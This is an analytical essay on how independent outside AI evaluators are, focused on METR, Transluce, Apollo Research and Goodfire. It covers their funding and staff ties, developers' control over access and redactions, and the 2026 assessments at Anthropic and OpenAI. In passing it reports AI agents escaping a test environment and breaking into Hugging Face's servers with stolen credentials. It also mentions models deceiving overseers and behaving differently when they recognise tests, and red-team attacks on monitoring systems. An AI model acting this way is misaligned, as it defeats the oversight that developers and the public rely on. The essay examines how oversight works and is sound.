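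The AIUC-1 certificate covers data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attacks and prevention of errors, according to Fieldguide (2026), a software company whose agents hold it. These requirements mostly address risks to the businesses that use the agents. An agent could meet all four and still help its user deceive people outside the business.

Retesting every quarter can catch faults that updates introduce. Because AIUC also insures AI agents, it has a reason to want strict tests, but only for harms its policies cover.

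The accounting profession has several roles in this market. Its professional body promotes the offering, accountants can earn fees from the examinations, and Fieldguide sells its certified agents to accounting firms. KPMG's US firm advertises that it was the first of the Big Four to have an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. Accounting firms therefore have reason to want the certificate to look credible, and some also have reason to want it to be easy to get.

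### The case for professional firms

Accountants had professional rules for giving outside opinions long before anyone audited AI. They must follow standards on evidence and independence, other accountants review their work, and regulators can punish them. Albert notes that the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. The case did not involve X, but it shows that accountants can breach their professional duties and that a regulator can act when they do. Few specialist AI evaluators face similar penalties.

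CPA Canada and the AICPA argue in *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) that accountants are especially well placed to check AI. Both professional bodies represent people who would earn money from the work. Their standards are also still being updated. In February 2026 the AICPA decided to seek comments on new rules for opinions on matters other than financial accounts, partly to cover emerging subjects (AICPA, 2026).

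Size is another advantage. Three firms staffed 17 large DSA audits in the same year, which small research groups would struggle to do. Liability is a more doubtful advantage. It gives auditors a reason to be careful, but if Albert is right about the DSA audits, they may protect themselves by giving no opinion.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, wants clearer rules about who may do this work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord, in which AI companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators, for not defining who is qualified or independent. Two developers could therefore keep the same pledge with assessments of very different quality.

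Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, independent quality reviews and reports that state what the assessor left out. She warns that customers could mistake a narrow favourable report for a general endorsement, as happened with HireVue. Her proposal would also require assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work and record how they manage conflicts. Accenture could meet that requirement and keep its Claude business, but meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's condition would mean giving up most of that business. After Enron, disclosure alone looks like a weak way to stop assessors from protecting their accounts.

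Desai has an interest in the outcome because her firm, Schellman, provides the services she discusses, as a note above her Fortune article discloses. She praises the AICPA and AIUC offering, and Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit companies against AIUC-1. Strict qualifications could help customers avoid incompetent assessors, but they would also protect accredited firms like hers from new competitors. Desai recognises that accountants and technical evaluators have different skills, and that neither group can assess every part of an AI system.

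### Is competence or independence scarcer?

The public learns about a fault only if an evaluator finds it and reports it. Suppose a consultancy finds 80 per cent of serious faults and publishes half of what it finds, while an independent research group finds 30 per cent and publishes everything. The public would hear about 40 per cent of the faults from the consultancy and 30 per cent from the research group. The consultancy could raise its figure most by publishing more of its findings, while the research group, which already publishes everything, would have to get better at finding faults.

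The DSA audits suggest that auditors are short of both the willingness to criticise and the technical skill. FTI's main criticisms of X concerned missing or inadequate risk assessments, which any competent auditor could have noticed. The other firms had the staff to make similar judgements and mostly chose not to, so they seem to have lacked willingness more than skill. Recommendation algorithms are harder to audit, because testing them requires technical knowledge that accounting firms may lack. In 2024 EY's technology chief told Axios that he did not know how, technically, the firm would certify an AI system.

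Anthropic and Accenture can reduce the shortage of skilled evaluators by hiring and training people, and their planned $2 billion should help. Independence is harder to secure this way, because the more a developer pays to build up an evaluator, the more the evaluator has to lose by criticising the developer. For frontier models, independent evaluators are therefore likely to remain scarce for longer than skilled ones, unless someone other than the developer funds them.

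When an evaluator's published report omits a fault that later causes harm, a regulator could check what the evaluator told the developer in private. If the private report omits the fault too, the evaluator probably lacked skill or access. If the private report includes it, and publishing it would not have helped attackers, the evaluator probably lacked independence.

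## Evaluators tied to AI companies through donors, investors and staff

Some evaluators, such as METR, accept no payment from AI companies, so they have no audit fees or consulting contracts to protect. They could still have reasons to favour a developer because of their donors' investments or where their staff have worked or hope to work. Developers and their investors can also buy shares in evaluators that are start-ups.

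### Three indirect ties

An evaluator has a *donor tie* when its donor's wealth depends on a developer. If a foundation keeps most of its money in a developer's shares, a scandal at the developer leaves the foundation with less to give away.

An *investor tie* exists when a developer owns part of an evaluator, or when one investor owns part of both. Suppose a fund has $1 million in a testing start-up and $500 million in the developer that the start-up tests. The fund would lose less if the start-up went bankrupt than if the developer's value fell by 1 per cent.

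A *staff tie* arises when an evaluator's employees used to work for the developer, live among its staff or hope to join it. An assessor who wants a job at the developer has a reason not to embarrass the team that would hire her.

A developer has less control over most of these ties than over a fee. It can cancel an evaluator's contract but cannot order its shareholders to stop donating. The ties are also harder for readers to see, because a report may name its funders without disclosing what they own.

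### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give embedded evaluators employee-like access. He named METR as an example and compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Critics soon disputed METR's independence.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) traced METR's funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. By Bass's figures, Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass called METR an evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll" and argued that it had to avoid hurting Anthropic because many of METR's funders would collapse along with the company.

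Two days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a more detailed case. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at an audited company would generally have a conflict of interest.

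Gyges also traced funding through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers invested in Anthropic. Then called Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre from which METR split off. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent income includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

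Some of Gyges's objections would apply even to an evaluator without ties to AI companies. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives also saw existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. By that account, the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation at the time, but this does not settle whether the couple already expected the appointment.

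In late November, Bak-Coleman widened the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman mapped links between the members, AI companies, wealthy investors and charities. The map repeatedly shows billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities supporting evaluators, and staff moving between all three. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which also supports METR. The pattern has exceptions, such as the digital-rights group CDT. Bak-Coleman made the map with a lot of help from AI and invited corrections.

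A link on a map of these ties can stand for a large grant made last month or an advisory role held years ago, so the number of links is a poor measure of how much pressure an evaluator is under.

### What the evaluators disclose about their money

METR's page about itself, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describe three approaches to industry money.

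| Evaluator | Fees for evaluations | Other support linked to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none | Uses free tokens, but refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies |
| Transluce | Allows them, but had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy | Received 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a market rate | Refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates |

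METR's policy contradicts Bass's remark about the payroll. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small income from advising the European AI Office.

METR does, however, have funders linked to Anthropic investors. Its list of funding includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, invested in the same round. The list does not include Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving or RAND, but it is incomplete, so it neither confirms nor rules out the route that Gyges describes. It also gives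 no amounts, so readers cannot tell from it what share of METR's income comes from donors with Anthropic shares.

The free tokens (units of model use that developers normally sell) are a more direct benefit. Gyges argues that an evaluator can't be independent if it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. The tokens METR needs to test a company's model are arguably just part of having access to it. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and would have to buy them if a developer withdrew the offer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, so it matters how much of METR's other work relies on free tokens.

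Transluce publishes the figures that METR's list lacks. In 2025, 32 per cent of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from that of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Suppose a harsh report on Anthropic made losing the 32 per cent 50 percentage points more likely. Under the earlier formula's other assumptions, an evaluator that cared only about money would then be honest only if the chance of exposure was above 59 per cent. If the loss became only 5 points more likely, the threshold would be about 6 per cent.

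The lower figure seems more realistic. Employees make their own decisions, and some may donate because they want outsiders to criticise their employer. But they could still all stop giving for the same reason, such as a fall in the value of their Anthropic shares.

Apollo Research takes payment from clients, so it still has an ordinary conflict of interest. But each payment is for a defined piece of work, and Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Readers can also notice a fee more easily than a donor's shares in an AI company.

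In 2025, Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, led the $50 million funding round. Anthropic's equity rule for evaluators does not cover cases where the developer owns part of the evaluator.

Goodfire is also one of OpenAI's outside assessors, so it has the same mixed incentives as a consultancy that works for one developer and audits its rival. Transluce is in a similar position, since it is about to begin an assessment at OpenAI and gets much more money from Anthropic's employees than from OpenAI's. Indirect ties can make an evaluator too strict with a company's rivals as well as too lenient with the company itself.

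### A donor who profits from the company it warns about

Suppose a foundation whose only asset is $5 billion of a developer's shares gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If a harsh report from the evaluator lowered the share price by 2 per cent, the foundation would lose $100 million, ten times its yearly grant. It would therefore have a strong financial reason to want a mild report.

A foundation that cared only about its shares in an AI developer would have little reason to fund people to look for the developer's faults, so a foundation that does this probably wants something besides money. It might fund a friendly evaluator to keep out a stricter one, but critics would need evidence for that, such as a donor who drops evaluators after harsh findings.

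The evaluator's own incentive is also much weaker than Bass suggests. If the foundation cut all its grants in proportion to the fall in the value of its shares, the evaluator would lose $200,000 a year. It would lose the full $10 million only if the foundation punished it for the report or the developer went bankrupt. The donor's attitude to criticism therefore matters more than the size of its shareholding, unless the findings could bankrupt the developer.

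Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that a donor whose shares now belong to a charity can no longer profit personally, and answered that the problem is structural, whatever the donor intends. In the example, a transfer would remove the donor's prospect of personal profit, but the charity's budget would still rise and fall with the share price. Selling the shares would remove both incentives, though the charity would give up any future growth. In the second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

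### Staff who could work for the developer

METR's founder argued in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety claims increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR has to compete with frontier companies to hire people who can check such claims. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* describes the same competition and lists former Google DeepMind research scientists among Transluce's staff.

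A panel of retired judges might have no ties to AI companies and no expertise in AI. If a developer showed the panel that its model had behaved well in 1,000 tests, an experienced researcher might check whether the model had recognised the tests and behaved differently because of it. The judges might not know that this can happen, or might have to ask the developer's staff whether it did. Their report could favour the developer even though nobody on the panel had any reason to please it.

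This supports the defence, which Curi attributes to AI companies and safety officials, that the field is small and developers' former employees are well suited to testing models. But it does not justify every staff tie, because an evaluator can assign a former Anthropic researcher to examine OpenAI. It can also recruit from universities or computer security, where people may have relevant skills without close friends at the company they test.

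Job offers are harder to manage because the most capable assessors are also the ones developers most want to hire. METR has disclosed that one of its assessors was in job talks with Anthropic. Disclosure lets readers discount that person's judgement, but readers also need to know what the assessor worked on. An assessor who decided which evidence to trust could have influenced the conclusion far more than one who only formatted graphs.

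Recusal goes further by keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the work. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. As published, the rule would not cover the social ties that worry Gyges, such as friendships or shared houses.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has less reason to reject someone who hopes to join OpenAI than someone who hopes to join Anthropic.

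### Findings that developers would not have chosen

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The criticism did not end the relationship, as Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months later.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence against the strongest claims about METR's dependence. It does not show what would happen if METR called a model too dangerous to release, which would harm Anthropic far more.

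There is also some evidence of restraint in criticizing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four developers, says that METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It adds that METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies and stands by its conclusions. A careful evaluator would leave out weak claims anyway. The omissions would bias the report only if METR had a lower standard for flattering claims, which a second evaluator could check by reading METR's notes.

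METR's small size limits what it can find, whatever its incentives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. An evaluator of this size can study one question in depth, but it would easily miss problems elsewhere in a company with thousands of employees.

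### Commercial and ideological bias

An evaluator's beliefs can also lead it to favour a finding. METR exists to study whether developers might lose control of AI, and many people who choose such work already think the danger is serious. If a model deletes a file during a test, an evaluator worried about rogue AI may suspect sabotage, while one who thinks such fears are exaggerated may see a programming error. Neither gains money from its answer, so rules about fees would not change either view.

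Bass accuses METR's network of both protecting Anthropic and spreading fear of AI, which supposedly makes Anthropic's products look powerful. This argument cannot be tested, because it counts any finding, whether mild or alarming, as evidence of bias.

A testable version of Bass's suspicion would separate findings about a model's power from findings about the company's conduct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) belongs to the first group. Its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before might alarm the public but please investors. The May criticism of Anthropic's reasoning belongs to the second group and is much harder to use as advertising. If evaluators with ties to Anthropic often produced the first kind of finding and hardly ever the second, Bass's suspicion would look stronger.

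Some people who share METR's fears make nearly the opposite complaint. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose author wants to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations ended up helping AI companies. An evaluator could exaggerate the technology's dangers and still be too gentle about a particular company's behavior, so criticism from both directions does not show that METR is neutral.

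Shared beliefs also affect which harms evaluators study. METR's mission is to study loss of control, so the public would learn little about biased hiring software from its work, even if that work were perfectly accurate.

To limit ideological bias, an evaluator could agree with a sceptic in advance on what a test result would mean. In the deleted-file example, they might agree to call the deletion sabotage only if the model deletes the file more often when the file could expose the model's mistakes.

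### Bias and public trust

METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, requires staff to judge whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if every potential conflict were published in full. An evaluator can fail this test without having changed any of its findings. Bak-Coleman applies the test by asking how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that supported an environmental inspector. Most people would probably trust that inspector less.

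If officials ignore an accurate warning because they think the evaluator is too close to Anthropic, the public is no safer than if nobody had measured anything. But if they replace METR with a less skilled firm that has no such ties, they may learn less from the new reports even if they trust them more.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. A favourable review might restore some trust, but it would not show whether METR's findings were right. A second evaluator, preferably one with different donors, staff and beliefs, would have to repeat part of the work to check them.

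Another Forum member may not be independent enough of METR. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member and former METR chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. A government institute would be more independent, but the UK's AI Security Institute, an obvious candidate, helps fund METR.

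## Control through access and publication terms

A second evaluator could repeat METR's work at Anthropic only if Anthropic gave it access. A developer therefore has power even over evaluators it has never paid, because it decides who gets access, what they see, what they may publish and whether they can return.

### How access can shape a report

OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, which can affect a report before any work begins. Suppose one of Transluce's best researchers has publicly criticised OpenAI. Transluce might not propose her, to avoid a delay, and OpenAI would never have to reject her.

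Evaluators can report only the faults they have a chance to see. If a company has ten models and two of them deceive their overseers, an evaluator that examines three at random has a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. If the company picks the three, readers cannot work out that chance, even if the company had a sensible reason for its choice.

The stage at which a model is tested also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release, which was common until recently, could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that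 a company uses internally long before it sells them.

Limits on publication can change an evaluator's conclusions as well as its evidence. METR has said it leaves out some unflattering claims that it cannot solidly defend. If a developer removes the evidence for a claim, the claim becomes harder to defend in public, and a careful evaluator may drop it without being asked.

The prospect of future access can give an evaluator a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a harsh report need not end the relationship, but Transluce cannot be sure that OpenAI would respond the same way.

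### What the 2026 agreements allow

METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The OpenAI agreements followed in November.

| Agreement | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them |
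| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during one large training run, and the systems meant to detect misbehaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | An embedded team of researchers | The inner workings of models during training |

The scope of the OpenAI work is narrow, but evaluators have some freedom within it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will see selected alignment tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so an unreasonable refusal could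 embarrass the company.

Transluce and Apollo Research control the wording of their reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research says these redactions may remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request one "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Both evaluators may tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

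Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released ones. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its overseers, the committee would learn this, but the public version would leave it out. The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm.

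Apollo Research also needs OpenAI's help to publish what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI turned off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo Research can publish this if it confirms the fact independently, perhaps from the system's logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

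This rule has a fair reason behind it, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But asking for an attestation could reveal the source. If only three people knew about the monitoring system, OpenAI could easily guess which of them had talked.

Disagreements in Transluce's pilot go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. The pilot has no outside arbitrator, so Transluce's main leverage is its right to describe the dispute in public.

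OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes a protocol on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops an assessor from taking a job at a company for some time after examining it. Transluce does not mention a cooling-off period in its list of terms.

METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Goodfire's role looks more commercial, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

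### Altman's promise

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI. Transluce says plainly that its own access is not comparable to that.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who hasn't been approved therefore couldn't discuss a concern with Apollo in private.

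Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator that does not know about a failed experiment will not ask for its records, but it might learn about the experiment from a researcher or a Slack discussion.

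OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said these assessors would have deep access to some of the company's "most sensitive tools and models".

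Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He thinks this looks like a retreat but hopes the pilots will lead to broader access.

OpenAI had set out narrower plans within days of the pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document from 22 September that listed four areas for assessment. In it, OpenAI said that assessors' access should let them challenge the company's assumptions, but also that developers should get time to fix faults before publication and could request redactions. Fixing faults first protects users from attackers who might exploit them. But readers may then hear of a fault only after it has been fixed, so they need to know how long it lasted.

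A narrow assessment can still find real problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, run with an employee of Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. Both questions were specific enough for one or two people to answer in three weeks, which would not be enough time to show that a company's safety practices were sound in general.

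### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's main question at Anthropic was how much AI had sped up the development of new AI. If AI systems do more and more of that work, each generation could help build the next one sooner, which is called recursive self-improvement.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and goals. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

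The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

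Readers can examine and dispute this part of the argument, but they can't do so for much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR kept the right to freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

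METR disagreed with Anthropic's own account in two places. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic believed this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

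METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" would also describe a factor of 1.1. A reader who took it to mean 1.5 would have thought that AI was adding about half as much speed as the indicator implied.

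The other disagreement was over the early warning threshold, which METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed. Anthropic let METR publish both disagreements. Without METR's access, the public would probably have seen only the August wording.

Developers can keep evidence from readers by summarizing it, which is harder to notice than a redaction because a summary can look complete. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But the report relied heavily on unpublished material, such as an internal survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

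### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

A reader who cannot see the evidence can still learn from a verdict, provided the evaluator is usually right. Suppose an evaluator examines 200 models, half of them dangerous, and rates 95 of the safe models and 20 of the dangerous ones low-risk. A model rated low-risk then has an 83 per cent chance of being safe (95 out of 115), up from 50 per cent before the assessment.

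If the evaluator publishes its evidence and outside researchers catch half of the 20 mistakes, the figure rises to 90 per cent. If the evaluator were less reliable and had wrongly cleared 50 of the dangerous models, publication would raise the figure from 66 to 79 per cent. Published evidence is therefore most useful when readers have reason to doubt the evaluator. Readers who distrust METR because of its donors or its staff's friendships lose more from Anthropic's redactions than those who trust it.

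The evidence left after a company removes some can also mislead readers. Suppose METR had ten equally strong pieces of evidence, six suggesting that the pace of research had doubled and four suggesting that it had not. If Anthropic removed five of the six because they described useful methods, readers would see one piece for doubling and four against it. They would do better to trust METR's verdict, which was based on all ten, than to judge from the published evidence.

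Something like this may have happened in November. Evidence that could help rivals work faster probably includes evidence of what has made Anthropic faster, so the public part of the report may make the acceleration look weaker than it did to METR.

METR's verdict calls for more caution than an instrument reading because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another evaluator might have seen the same documents and estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.5. Readers can reasonably conclude that a well-informed group thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they cannot tell how strongly the redacted evidence supported that judgement.

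Redactions matter most for predictions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. A government that wanted to act on that finding, for example by preparing emergency rules, would have a strong reason to ask for the unredacted report first.

Redactions are easier to trust when an evaluator has read both versions of a report and can tell the public whether the cuts change the overall picture, although readers still have to take the evaluator's word for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work.

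### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees being willing to talk to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. In a statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

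Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it. They said Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood, and Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material for his work with other companies. Wang had received the email access for recruiting and had asked the IT department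 to end it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they said, she told the executive within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what he sincerely believed was his job, especially if the rule was new or unclear. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages or the policies.

The dismissals could affect later evaluations whichever account is right. Employees who do not know which rule Korbak broke may tell evaluators as little as possible to be safe, even if nobody orders them to keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues said their former coworkers were already afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

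They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but its November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI had announced redactions and other limits in September, before the dismissals, so the dismissals cannot explain all of the restrictions.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as a warning about leaving safety to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is more likely than most to hear from employees with grievances. Still, his point about self-policing does not depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith, because the company alone decided what counted as a breach and how much to explain.

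### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A method that halves the cost of training a model might be worth billions of dollars, and a rival could copy it from a few paragraphs in an evaluator's report. People worried about the speed of AI progress may also want such methods kept secret, because publishing them would help every developer move faster.

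Outside evaluators can be a security risk too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards, so weak controls at the evaluator can endanger other people's systems.

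These reasons support some restrictions better than others. The risk of theft is a reason to make evaluators work on OpenAI's devices, as Transluce will. Trade secrets justify removing a training method from a public report, but not withholding it from an evaluator who works in a secure office and has signed a confidentiality agreement. A ban on publishing any results about internal models is broader than necessary if Transluce could report how often a model deceived its overseers without revealing how OpenAI built it.

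The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would bar embedded evaluators from other significant business with frontier developers, which addresses financial pressure. METR took no fee from Anthropic and still could not publish most of its best evidence, so financial conditions need to be paired with conditions on access and publication.

Even well-written conditions are hard to enforce while they remain voluntary. If OpenAI refused a reasonable request from Transluce, Transluce could complain, publish the refusal or leave. If it left, it would lose the access that made the work possible, and OpenAI could look for a less demanding evaluator.

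### Inspectors with a legal right to enter

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who do not need the consent of the companies they supervise. Inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants do not need consent either.

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants to give its resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Altman promised something similar, but a smaller pilot replaced the promised access two months later. A nuclear plant cannot make that kind of change.

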